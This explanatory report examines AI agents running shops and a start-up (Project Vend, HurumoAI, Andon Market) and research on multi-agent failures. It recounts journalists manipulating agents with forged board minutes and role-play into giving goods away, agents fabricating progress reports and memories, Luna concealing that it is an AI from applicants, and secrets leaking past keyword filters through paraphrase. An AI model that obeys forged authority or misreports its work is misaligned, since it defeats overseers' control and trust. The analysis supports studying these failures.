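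The founders remember it slightly differently. They say someone persuaded Claudius that the vote was for the job itself, got his friends to vote for him, and held the post until he resigned the next day. Earlier in the same vote, another employee had passed himself off as Apple's chief executive and convinced Claudius that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, which gave it 164,000 votes.

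A simple program that counted one vote per Slack account would have prevented the false totals, since Claudius accepted whatever number people gave it. The larger mistake was letting a chat message change who ran the business. Andon Labs saw the same problem elsewhere when one of its agents created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. If the people running the project had recorded Seymour's appointment in software that Claudius couldn't edit, Mihir would have gained no power over the shop, even if Claudius had still congratulated him.

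### The forged board notes

Anthropic's employees were playing around, and most of them knew how the models worked. To test the system on outsiders, the company lent it to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal for three weeks from mid-November 2025. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the paper's columnist Joanna Stern, describes the trial.

The first version had one agent, Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7 and needed a person to approve its purchases. It was strict while only a few people could talk to it, and said it would never order a PlayStation. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free snacks. A colleague then cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation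 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

Stern was responsible for approving purchases, so she apparently approved the PlayStation. She was running an experiment and had reasons to let it go wrong. But her control over purchases couldn't have prevented the free snacks, because Claudius could change prices without asking.

The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour as chief executive. Claudius started with a balance of $1,000 and could now place orders of up to $80 by itself. That limit would stop it from buying a PlayStation in a single order, but twelve $80 orders would use up almost the whole balance. A company that limits each order would usually want a weekly limit too.

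For a while the new version refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a document stating that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She added forged board minutes, which suspended Seymour's approval authority and halted all sales for profit.

Both agents recognised the forgery. Claudius told Seymour that the notes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt to take over its authority. Seymour sensibly told Claudius to demand confirmation from one of four named people and to follow no instructions from the notes until a board member had verified them. But after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything became free again.

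Unlike with the onion contract, where neither agent realised there was a problem, the agents here spotted the deception and wrote down the right response, but nothing made them follow it. Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that the context window might have filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and instructions. The longer the two agents debated the notes, the more text they added to it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the test, said this model also had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic's customers use.

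A human chief executive with the same doubts would have called a director. Seymour could have had an equivalent, such as a button that only the project's real owners could press. The software would have blocked any attempt to set prices to zero until they pressed it, however often the agents changed their minds.

The test can't show whether the team did better than the single agent, because the second version also had a newer model and the journalists had already spent a week practising on the first. Ordinary customers would rarely put in so much effort for free crisps, but a shop open to everyone has to withstand its most determined visitors. In this test, a forged PDF and some patience were enough to fool it.

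### Newer models in the same roles

The founders told Latent Space that by June 2026 the agents were using the latest Sonnet model and had divided the work more clearly. Seymour ran new projects, such as a mystery box for customers, while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius had also become better at quoting sensible prices, so it needed a strict manager less. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has kept a lead agent in charge of specialist agents in its later businesses.

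The agents could now buy things from Amazon themselves, which led to a new kind of mistake. Once, Seymour told Claudius not to place an order because Seymour would place it. Claudius had already started the checkout and hadn't read the message. It completed the purchase and posted a cheerful report just below Seymour's instruction. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its instructions and that they would need to talk about Claudius's job.

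The Amazon order went through because an instruction in a chat has no effect until the other agent reads it, not because Claudius had really disobeyed. In August 2025, Andon Labs had described a chief executive agent that worked with two operations agents for months without either trying to overrule or bypass it. If the checkout software had required Seymour's approval at payment, Claudius's timing wouldn't have mattered.

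The phase-two shop was an autonomous executive agent team by the four tests, though a weak one. Its agents covered several functions in separate roles, weighed profit against pleasing customers, and set prices without a person's approval. They usually favored pleasing customers, and a person at Anthropic still had to make Claudius's purchases.

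## HurumoAI: a start-up staffed by agents

In June 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff began building HurumoAI, a software company in which all his colleagues would be AI agents, and he recorded the results for a podcast. Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025) traces the idea to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who speculated that one person with an army of AI agents would soon have a billion-dollar company. HurumoAI's agents had job titles before the company had a product, unlike Project Vend's agents, which had separate jobs in a working shop.

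| Agent | Post | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Law | Chief executive | Emailed investors and met them on video calls |
| Megan Flores | Sales and marketing | Wrote the press release; supervised an intern |
| Ash Roy | Technology and product | Explained the app to the intern and took her criticisms |
| Jennifer Narro | Human resources | Sent the intern her job offer and contract |
| Tyler Talmadge | Junior sales | Joined meetings while there was nothing to sell |

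Ratliff calls himself the "mostly silent co-founder". *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes him and Kyle as co-chief executives.

### What started the agents working

The agents ran on Lindy, a commercial platform for building AI employees. Each had an email address, a Slack account, and a phone line with a synthetic voice. *Outdoor Debugging* (2025), an episode of Ratliff's podcast Shell Game, explains how he and his technical adviser, a Stanford student called Matty Bohacek, set them up.

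They gave each agent a trigger, such as the arrival of an email, and a series of steps. Suppose someone emails Kyle to ask for a business plan. A language model first judges whether the email needs an answer. If it does, the software looks up Kyle's memory, which is a Google document. The model can then use any tools Ratliff has switched on, perhaps to search the web or write a document, before it sends a reply. The software then adds a summary of the exchange to the memory.

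The agents sat idle until a message arrived, a calendar alert went off or Ratliff told them to do something. The message could come from another agent, so they could also set each other to work. Ratliff said in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026) that he and Bohacek had wondered whether the agents might build the whole company within a week, or even five minutes.

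Once triggered, the agents could do a lot without approval. After one instruction from Ratliff, Kyle found more than a hundred investors who had backed AI companies, listed them in a spreadsheet and emailed them. Some of the addresses were wrong, but Ratliff points out that a human researcher would have got some wrong too. He also says that the agents wrote all the app's code.

The agents did much worse when they had to decide whether something was worth doing. If a stranger suggested a new feature and they had the means to build it, they tended to start building. Ratliff found that jobs like this took him longer to supervise than to do himself.

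Ratliff also chose the tools and triggers, paid the bills, and edited the prompts whenever something unexpected happened. He could make the agents hold their emails as drafts for him to check, but he couldn't do the same with their Slack messages. When he went camping for a weekend, he shut all the agents down. Lindy emailed him estimates of the time he had saved. The estimate for one week was 21 hours and 40 minutes over 326 tasks, or about four minutes a task. Ratliff thought the method was debatable, and a fair figure would subtract the hours he spent checking the agents' work.

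### How an invention becomes a memory

The summary at the end of each exchange caused one of the company's worst problems, because it recorded whatever an agent had said, true or not. When Ratliff first asked Kyle about its background, the model made up a Stanford education and two earlier start-ups, and the software saved these in Kyle's memory. The next time someone asked, the model repeated them from memory, which added another entry. By February 2026 Ratliff thought Kyle's memory ran to about 300 pages.

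An invented degree does little harm to a fictional character, but progress reports went through the same process. Rock-Torcivia reports that Ash once described in detail a 40% improvement in the app's performance on phones when no one had done any development work. A model with no record of any work can still generate what a technology chief would plausibly say. The software then saves the answer, so the next conversation begins with a written record of the improvement and no obvious sign that it is false.

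Ratliff said in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that the agents made up about 10% of what they told him. This figure is an impression rather than a count, but even that rate would be serious for a company, because a plan often depends on several of the agents' statements.

Outsiders could add false memories too. Ratliff found that if a stranger reminded Kyle of a trip they had supposedly taken together, Kyle would agree and claim to remember what they ate. The trip then went into Kyle's memory, and Kyle would treat the stranger as an old friend. Ratliff had to check the agents' memories periodically and delete the falsehoods by hand.

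A better design would record agents' claims separately from confirmed results. Suppose the kitchenware shop's purchasing agent says it has ordered 200 kettles when it hasn't. If the software saves this as a fact, the marketing agent may pay to advertise kettles the shop doesn't have. The shop could instead save the statement as "the purchasing agent said it ordered 200 kettles", and record an order only when the supplier's system returns an order number. This wouldn't help with a promise made over the phone, which leaves no order number, but it would catch most invented work.

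### The offsite

One Monday in June, Ratliff asked on Slack what everyone had done at the weekend. Several agents described hikes near San Francisco, and he joked that it sounded like "an offsite in the making". The agents started planning one. Hoping to end the discussion, Ratliff asked Kyle for a spreadsheet of options, but Kyle never produced it because Ratliff had forgotten to give Kyle the ability to make spreadsheets. Ratliff logged off to do some work, and two hours later, according to Shell Game, the agents had exchanged more than 150 messages.

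Every incoming message was a trigger, including Ratliff's requests to stop. The agents replied to those as well, some to say that they had noticed the request. They fell silent only after using up the $30 of credit on his Lindy account. (Rock-Torcivia writes that Ratliff shut them down, but in his own account he couldn't.)

Agents can start a runaway conversation even if none of them is very talkative. In a channel with five agents, each message reaches four others. If each agent replies to one message in five, a message produces 0.8 replies on average, and the conversation ends after about five messages. If each replies to every second message, the number of new messages doubles each round on average, and the channel holds about 255 messages after seven rounds.

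Bohacek wrote a program to run meetings in which the agents spoke in turn and stopped after a fixed number of turns. An eight-turn meeting of four agents cost 40 cents. The agents still wasted turns complimenting each other, but they settled on a logo and worked on plans for the website. Ratliff later instructed them to join any conversation only once or twice.

The empty account had worked as a spending limit, but a poor one, because it would have stopped useful work along with the chatter. Lindy now describes a more selective control in the documentation for its Teammate product. If a task uses far more credit than usual, the software pauses it until a person chooses to continue or stop. Unlike Ratliff's pleas on Slack, the pause doesn't depend on the agent's response.

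### An intern with an AI manager

In the autumn, HurumoAI hired a human intern to promote the app on social media for 20 hours a week. She knew her managers were AI agents. Shell Game's *Welcome Aboard* (2026) covers what happened and includes recordings of many of the calls.

When the intern's first call with Megan, the agent supervising her, cut off and she rang back, Megan had no record of the conversation because its memory took a while to update. The intern then promised some work by Monday but missed the deadline. A human manager would probably have asked about it on Tuesday, but Megan did nothing until Thursday, when Ratliff realised that he had never scheduled a follow-up and told the agent to send one.

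The intern said she had sent samples, but Ratliff couldn't find them. She also missed two calls, one because of a pet emergency. He concluded that the internship was over, and Megan dismissed her by voicemail. He later discovered that some emails to her had gone to an address that didn't exist, so she may not have been to blame for every unanswered email.

Two weeks after the dismissal, Megan sent the intern a Slack message about a meeting the next day and an upcoming holiday, though the holiday had already passed. Megan seems to have drawn on an old entry in its memory. The message reached the intern because Ratliff had forgotten to close her Slack account. When she replied that Megan had fired her, Megan denied it, and she sent a screenshot of the voicemail. Ratliff then stopped Megan from replying on its own and told it what to write.

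The intern agreed to come back for three weeks, so Megan called Jennifer, the head of human resources, to arrange it. Jennifer hadn't known about the dismissal because the two agents had separate memories and neither had contacted the other about it. Megan also told Jennifer that the intern had shown it some good work. This was a false memory, but Jennifer accepted it as a reason to take the intern back.

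The second attempt produced a social media plan and two posts on LinkedIn. When the intern asked whether the plan had arrived, Megan repeatedly told her that it hadn't, although the email was in Megan's inbox. Jennifer sent her a burst of near-identical greetings, and Tyler told her it was "a real person". After her contract ended, she stopped replying to the company and to Ratliff. But Rock-Torcivia reports that she felt less judged by the agents than she would have by human colleagues, and more comfortable sharing ideas.

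A single staff list that the software checked before any agent messaged an employee would have prevented the message sent after the dismissal, and Jennifer would have known about the dismissal. Instead, five HurumoAI agents each kept a separate record about themselves.

### An app with users and no revenue

HurumoAI built an app called Sloth Surf for people who are about to waste time online. They say what they were going to look at, and an agent looks at it for them and emails a summary. The company released a test version in early November 2025. By the middle of the month, the app had 2,000 users, according to Shell Game's *Launch* (2026).

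That number reflects the podcast's publicity as well as the agents' work. The app had a couple of hundred users before the first episode about the company came out, and Ratliff says HurumoAI's profile took off afterwards. Without the podcast, the app might have stayed at a few hundred users. The publicity also gave the agents more to do. Hundreds of people wrote to them, and Shell Game's *Kyle vs. the World* describes the agents replying and setting up meetings.

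Kyle had no success with investors. One left a video call after saying it was disrespectful to send an AI instead of the founder. Another asked whether Kyle was an AI and hung up soon after it said yes. Even Lindy's chief executive, who had asked for feedback from a major customer, walked away from a call when the customer turned out to be Kyle. He later told Ratliff that agents weren't yet ready to run a whole company, but might be in a year, or maybe three.

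At the end of the series, in January 2026, Ratliff had an AI version of himself tell Kyle that it was taking over Ratliff's role. This would have left only agents at HurumoAI, but a month later Ratliff was still describing how he instructed them and corrected their mistakes. In May 2026 Rock-Torcivia reported that the company had some users but still no revenue or outside investment.

### Job titles and powers

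Ratliff expects that someone will soon build a valuable company with almost no human staff. He thinks the founder will probably be a programmer who directs a group of coding agents and has no head of human resources. His experience with HurumoAI gives some support to this view.

HurumoAI's agents were less distinct than their personas suggested. When they discussed their weekends, Tyler and Megan gave almost the same reply, down to the phrasing. They ran on the same model with the same settings, and Ratliff says they were "almost the same person" before their memories filled up. Those memories made them more different over time. Each agent also had its own inbox, so one could have information that another lacked, as when Jennifer was unaware of the dismissal.

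Having different information didn't give the agents different powers, however. Tyler, the most junior employee, chased the chief executive for the offsite spreadsheet, and Ratliff had to reprimand it to remind it of its rank. Nothing in the software stopped Megan from dismissing someone without involving the head of human resources. Kyle was the only agent listed as administrator of the Lindy account, but Ratliff paid for the credits.

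The agents came closest to a conflict between functions when the intern asked for a full-time job. Ash, who valued her opinions on the app, encouraged her and promised to mention it to Kyle and Jennifer. Jennifer put her off and told her to concentrate on her current work. A product chief and a personnel chief might well disagree about such a request, and a chief executive would have to decide. At HurumoAI, no one made a decision before the intern's contract ran out.

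The agents also had few competing interests. The app was free, and none of the five was in charge of finance, so no agent had to protect the cash that the others were spending. A finance agent that could freeze the account would have had a reason to stop the offsite discussion as soon as it began to cost money.

A company can test whether an agent's title carries any power by asking what the other agents could do if that agent were deleted. If the kitchenware shop's payment software refuses any order over £500 without the finance agent's approval, deleting the finance agent would change what the purchasing agent can buy. If the finance agent only comments on orders in a chat, deleting it would not. By this test, most of HurumoAI's titles only described how the agents talked.

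### One journalist's account

Most of what is known about HurumoAI comes from Ratliff, who built it to make a series about it. Failures make better episodes than routine work, so they are probably overrepresented. He also changed the models and prompts as he went and had no second company for comparison, so his account can't be used to estimate the failure rates that controlled experiments on agent teams aim to measure.

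Ratliff warns that people who haven't seen an AI experiment's prompts can't tell how much of the behaviour is a "stage play". This applies to HurumoAI too. He mentioned hard work in Kyle's original prompt, for instance, and Kyle then talked about it constantly. But he says in the podcast which of Megan's messages he had asked for, and listeners can hear many of the conversations.

Some of the failures might also be due to Ratliff's amateur design. He admits that a long document in date order is a bad way to store memories. However, Lindy's chief executive told him that many of the company's own internal agents used a Google document in the same way.

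HurumoAI passes two of the four tests, functions and execution. It passes the roles test only in a weak sense, because its agents' powers barely differed. It fails the trade-offs test because no agent is known to have settled a conflict between functions.

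## Andon Market: an agent that spends money and manages staff

Andon Labs, which ran the shops in Project Vend, opened a much larger one in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. Andon Market sells books, candles, prints, games and its own branded merchandise. Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, runs the shop. According to SFist (2026), its only limits were that it had to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. Luna had a company card from the start, whereas Claudius, the shopkeeper at Anthropic, had needed a person to make its purchases. Luna also managed human staff.

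### What Luna decides

Andon Labs told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which summarises the company's launch post of 9 April. The table draws on that article and two later ones, News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) and The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

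| Area | Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Registered the shop for waste collection; arranged a security system | Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month |
| Stock, prices and opening hours | Chose the goods and set the prices and hours | Attendants restock the shelves and greet customers |
| Contractors | Commissioned a muralist | The muralist painted the shop's logo |
| Hiring | Advertised the jobs, held the interviews, chose the staff | Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the pay |
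| Managing staff | Wrote the rota and the staff handbook | Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the one dismissal |
| Oversight | Asks Andon Labs for help when it gets stuck | Andon Labs receives alerts and can step in over Slack |

Thirteen days after the opening, Luna answered sceptics in an Andon Market post, *On Running a Real Business*. Luna wrote that, without prior human approval, it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made sale-or-return deals with artists, and changed the staff schedule. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported it to "the Board", its name for its advisers at Andon Labs.

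The post is a model's description of its own work, so it warrants some caution. Moneywise quotes Luna saying it struggles with "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure", and HurumoAI's agents described work that nobody had done. But the goods did arrive, and independent visitors saw them on the shelves. The post's other claim, that Luna "owns the outcomes", is weaker, because Andon Labs will still owe the rent if the shop closes next year.

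The alerts come from a separate program that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and notifies Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. This is close to the "human-on-the-loop" arrangement on the OECD's scale, in which an agent acts unless someone objects. It is better suited to dealing with forbidden actions than with failures to act, which were Luna's most serious failures, because when an agent fails to act there may be nothing to object to.

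### Candles, toilet covers and two mugs

Luna ordered too many candles early on, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The Next Web reports that Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 left over on sale. Luna also tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan, apparently because of a location menu on the review site Yelp. A spending limit probably would not have stopped the seat cover order, because the covers are cheap, but a rule requiring confirmation of unusually large quantities might have.

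Luna had staffing problems almost immediately. SFist says Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. The Next Web says the problem came a day later, when Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in.

In June, two members of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy some mugs. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. An employee in the shop couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna. It sent payment links that failed, and sometimes it didn't reply. The Next Web reports that the mugs arrived broken.

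The agent at Andon Market had so much authority that the shop couldn't trade without it. A human manager who goes out can leave an assistant to run the till, but Andon Market's assistant wasn't allowed to make any decisions, including whether to sell a mug at its marked price. One standing permission for staff to make such sales would have let the shop trade without the agent.

The shop has made sales but no profit. In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later.

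It's hard to say how bad that drop is. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly the whole amount. If the rent came out of Luna's account, sales roughly covered everything else, which would be respectable for a new shop that also had to buy its first stock. If Andon Labs paid the rent and wages separately, the shop did much worse than the balance suggests. The balance also leaves out the value of unsold goods.

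Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* says that Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, blamed the losses on Luna's lenient management and lack of business sense. Leniency towards staff can't explain much of the losses, since a small gift shop loses little money when it misses an hour of trade. Poor buying and missed sales seem more likely causes.

### Hiring without mentioning the boss

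Luna advertised on the jobs site Indeed and held about 20 interviews, most lasting 5 to 15 minutes, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Some applicants got an offer after a single call.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. When one remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" It explained that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. Applicants who would withdraw over this would want to know it before the interview, though a human recruiter might also keep quiet about a difficult boss. Andon Labs could have put a fixed disclosure in every advertisement and left the rest to Luna.

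The magazine Success reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes one attendant as the store lead, so the gap may have reflected different jobs. There are too few staff to tell whether Luna tends to pay women less. Either way, Andon Labs would have to justify the difference as the employer.

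### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced in a post titled "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire" that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. The dismissal probably happened some weeks earlier, because News Anyway says it came before a late opening in July. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives the fullest account of the steps in its summary of The Decoder's report on the post.

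1. Six days before hiring the worker, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further ones would bring dismissal.
2. Luna lost track of the handbook.
3. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. By Andon Labs' account, the worker had also bought food on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.
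4. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal, and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
5. Luna found the rules and proposed a warning. TechFeed describes it as verbal only, while Ynetnews calls it a formal one.
6. A researcher pointed out that the worker had already had several formal talks, including written warnings. Luna then went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
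7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

"Lost track" here means that nothing put the relevant handbook page into the model's input when someone arrived late, so each late arrival looked like a new, minor event. The handbook was still in Luna's stored memory, since Luna found it when told to look.

Missing records can't be the whole explanation, because Luna logged six late arrivals and a warning required only three, provided they were unexcused and close together. Someone who is late for three shifts out of four will, on average, reach the third late arrival by the fourth shift. A few lines of code that counted late arrivals could have flagged the problem in the worker's second week, without any judgement from a model.

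Luna could be strict about things it saw directly. It can watch staff through the security cameras, and when it noticed an employee using a phone during a quiet spell, it tightened the handbook's rules on phones. Petersson told NBC that this felt "dystopian", according to Moneywise. Luna may have acted on phone use and not on lateness because it could see a phone in a single image but would have had to add up several weeks of late openings to find a pattern.

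Before the review, Luna had given the worker escalating warnings and extra training for months but never took the next step, according to The Next Web. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier Andon Labs post, also reported by TechFeed, which says Luna and the company's café agent issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The two accounts may cover different periods, or the warnings may have been about other conduct.

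A newer model didn't solve the problem. Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal and on Claude Fable 5 by July, when an employee said they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the event as "no issue".

### Who fired the worker?

Luna did part of the planning, and people at Andon Labs did the rest. They started the review, told Luna where to look and supplied the fact that changed its recommendation. They then authorised the dismissal and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised that the employment be ended through a conversation, so a person would have to do it.

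The AI recommended the dismissal after its operators had twice prompted it to reconsider the case, and the operators dismissed the worker, so it is inaccurate to say that an AI fired a worker. In a passage quoted by The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs conceded that Luna "needed a nudge from us" but still called the case the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee.

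Petersson defends the stronger claim by saying that the company would have stepped in only if Luna had made an illegal or unethical decision. On this view, Luna had the right to decide, and Andon Labs had a veto that it chose not to use. Luna had described its powers similarly in April, when it wrote that it could "technically" fire people.

This would be convincing if Luna had raised the case itself. Andon Labs had more than a veto, because it raised the case and gave Luna more information after Luna proposed something milder. Suppose the kitchenware shop's owner asks her manager whether an assistant should stay. The manager suggests a warning, the owner replies that the assistant has already had several, and the manager then suggests letting him go. Most people would say that the owner and the manager decided together. If the manager had insisted on a warning, the owner might have dismissed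 the assistant anyway. Nobody knows what Andon Labs would have done if Luna had insisted, because Luna agreed.

At HurumoAI the roles were roughly reversed. Ratliff decided to end the internship, and an agent told the intern. Neither company had an agent that noticed the problem, made the decision and delivered the news. Legal rules on automated dismissal can depend on how much of the decision a person really made.

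The review still had some value, because people checked the facts and the policy, and the worker heard from a human. But the reviewers had themselves prompted Luna to look for grounds for dismissal. An independent check would need a reviewer who hadn't helped produce the recommendation.

### The same case with other models

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven current models, three times each. Four recommended dismissing the worker every time, and TechFeed reports that the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs didn't explain why. The company later tested the older GPT-4o, which chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

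The replays support Andon Labs' claim that most models would have reached the same decision as Luna, but three runs per model are too few to rank the models. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time would still do so in all three runs about half the time, and one that recommends it half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of never doing so. The replays also seem to test what a model does once someone has asked about the worker, while the harder part in the shop was noticing that there was something to ask.

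Luna may simply have agreed with whoever was prompting it, since Andon Labs had found its earlier agents "very sycophantic". The GPT-4o result is slight evidence against this. That model was known for agreeing with its users, so if the prompts had pushed hard for dismissal, it should have recommended it more often than one time in five. A better test would replay the same prompts with the record of a punctual employee. If the models still recommended dismissal, they would be responding mostly to the question and not to the employee's record.

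Luna was even more lenient when it looked for a replacement. One applicant's record gave several reasons for concern, including frequent job changes. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person and treated the many jobs as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed worker's conduct, the models asked to check references first in 18 of the 21 runs.

In the real shop, Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's referees. It arranged a paid trial shift anyway, then again recommended hiring the applicant. Seventeen of the 21 replays produced the same recommendation. The applicant was turned down only because Andon Labs had by then begun requiring at least one successful reference check before hiring.

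Unlike the reminder, which changed only what the models said they would do, the condition changed what happened. In Project Vend, Seymour likewise identified the right response to the forged board minutes and then abandoned it. A company that lets agents hire should therefore build the reference check into the software that issues the contract, so that no offer can go out until someone has recorded a reply.

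### The staff and the sceptics

The workers' accounts differ. One who has been at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found his colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about Luna's failure to run the shop profitably. Ynetnews reports that employees called working for an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting".

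Staff could have both reactions, since Luna is forgetful and also watches the cameras. Neither reveals much about how they would feel if their wages depended on Luna, because Andon Labs guarantees their pay. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's promise that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, followed by the words "For now."

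In April, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News suggested that the shop was a stunt. They asked for logs that separated human decisions from Luna's, and argued that its sales would only show that people find AI interesting. Luna's post conceded that curiosity brought in some customers and that this wouldn't sustain a three-year lease. It offered examples instead of the logs commenters had asked for.

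The founders have never presented the shop as a way to make money from retail. Axel Backlund told the Observer that they were "quite sure" AI would be capable of management. He and Petersson are using the shop to find out what Luna can't handle and to improve their tests of AI systems. This is a fair answer to the charge that the shop is only for publicity, but Andon Labs still benefits from attention because it sells its expertise in how agents behave. "AI fires human" drew much more attention than "AI forgets handbook" would have. To its credit, Andon Labs itself disclosed most of the embarrassing details.

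The attention also makes the sales figures harder to interpret, as the podcast did for HurumoAI's user numbers, because a shop with the same street and stock but a human manager would have had fewer reporters and tourists.

### The café in Stockholm

By early May, Andon Labs had a second such business, a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of the first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The staff put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

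The baristas could quickly spot problems that Mona had no way to see. They realized the eggs would explode if cooked, but Mona had already paid for them because it could order without asking. Sending the staff a daily list of planned orders an hour before it went to suppliers would have taken little effort and could have let them catch the mistake before Mona paid.

Mona was as lenient as Luna. Together, the two agents approved all 26 leave requests they received, and Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California's labour rules. Lichtenberg reports that the café still passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. Petersson told an audience member at a Fortune conference that such systems perform better the simpler the business is. The shop and the café are more complex than a vending machine because they involve contractors, staff and regulators.

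Most coverage describes Luna and Mona as single agents, but according to Lichtenberg, each of Andon Labs' businesses has a lead agent that acts as chief executive and sub-agents that handle purchasing, customer communications and logistics. Luna's own post is loosely consistent with this. It mentions a phone system that works "through Wren", but it is unclear from the post whether Wren is an agent or an ordinary program.

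If Lichtenberg is right, both businesses have several agents with separate jobs, but there's no sign that the sub-agents ever disagree with the lead agent or can refuse its requests. A purchasing agent that judged for itself what the staff bathroom needed might have questioned the order for 1,000 toilet covers. The lead agent seems to decide alone how to divide one budget between stock, contractors and staff hours.

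Andon Market passes the tests for functions and execution. It also passes the test for trade-offs because Luna settles them, though not yet profitably. It passes the fourth test, for roles, only if its sub-agents are as separate as Lichtenberg describes.

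## Failures that arise between agents

Whether Andon Market's sub-agents are really separate affects safety as well as the result of the roles test. Agents with separate jobs and information can each do their work properly and still together do something the company has forbidden.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) is an early catalogue of team failures. It sorts 1,642 records of agents at work into 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Some come from the system's design, such as having no rule for when to stop. Others come from poor coordination, as when one agent ignores another's input, or from poor checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues argued that better models won't be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026).

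The systems in that catalogue shared an orchestrator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. Agents in different departments of a company may share neither. An agent may then never learn that another agent could have helped it or, as happened at HurumoAI, that a colleague has dismissed someone.

### A secret that leaves through another department

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, study what happens when one department's agent lacks a fact that another department holds. They work at Atlassian, which makes workplace software, and they call the resulting failure a "context-fragmented violation". A series of actions is one if it meets two conditions:

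- Each action complies with company policy, judged by the records of the department whose agent takes it.
- The whole series breaks a company policy, judged by all the departments' records together.

In their main example, a company is working on a secret project called Titan, which a non-disclosure agreement covers.

1. The research agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. It is allowed to do this.
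2. The marketing agent, which has instructions to keep customers informed, receives the log.
3. It drafts an email to customers about recent improvements, including the one to Titan. Bug fixes are good news, and nothing in marketing's records marks the name as secret.
4. The email goes out, and the company has broken the agreement.

Agents constantly summarise and rephrase each other's work, which can remove the words a keyword filter looks for. Wu and Gong give the example of "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication", which becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security". A filter that blocks the word "Titan" would stop the first version but pass the last, although it comes from the same secret source. Wu and Gong call this loss of restrictions "semantic laundering".

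### Why checking one agent at a time fails

Wu and Gong prove that a check limited to one department's records can't reliably catch these violations. Their argument can be illustrated with two imaginary companies where marketing has the same records and receives the same log, but one company is keeping Titan secret and the other announced it last month. A checker that has access only to marketing's side gets the same input at both companies, so it has to give the same answer. Allowing the email would be wrong at the first company, and blocking it would be wrong at the second. A more capable model or a person would face the same problem. Checking the research agent as well doesn't help, because its log entry was allowed.

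A check on the whole team therefore has to cover where a piece of information came from, what restrictions its source department placed on it, and who is about to receive it.

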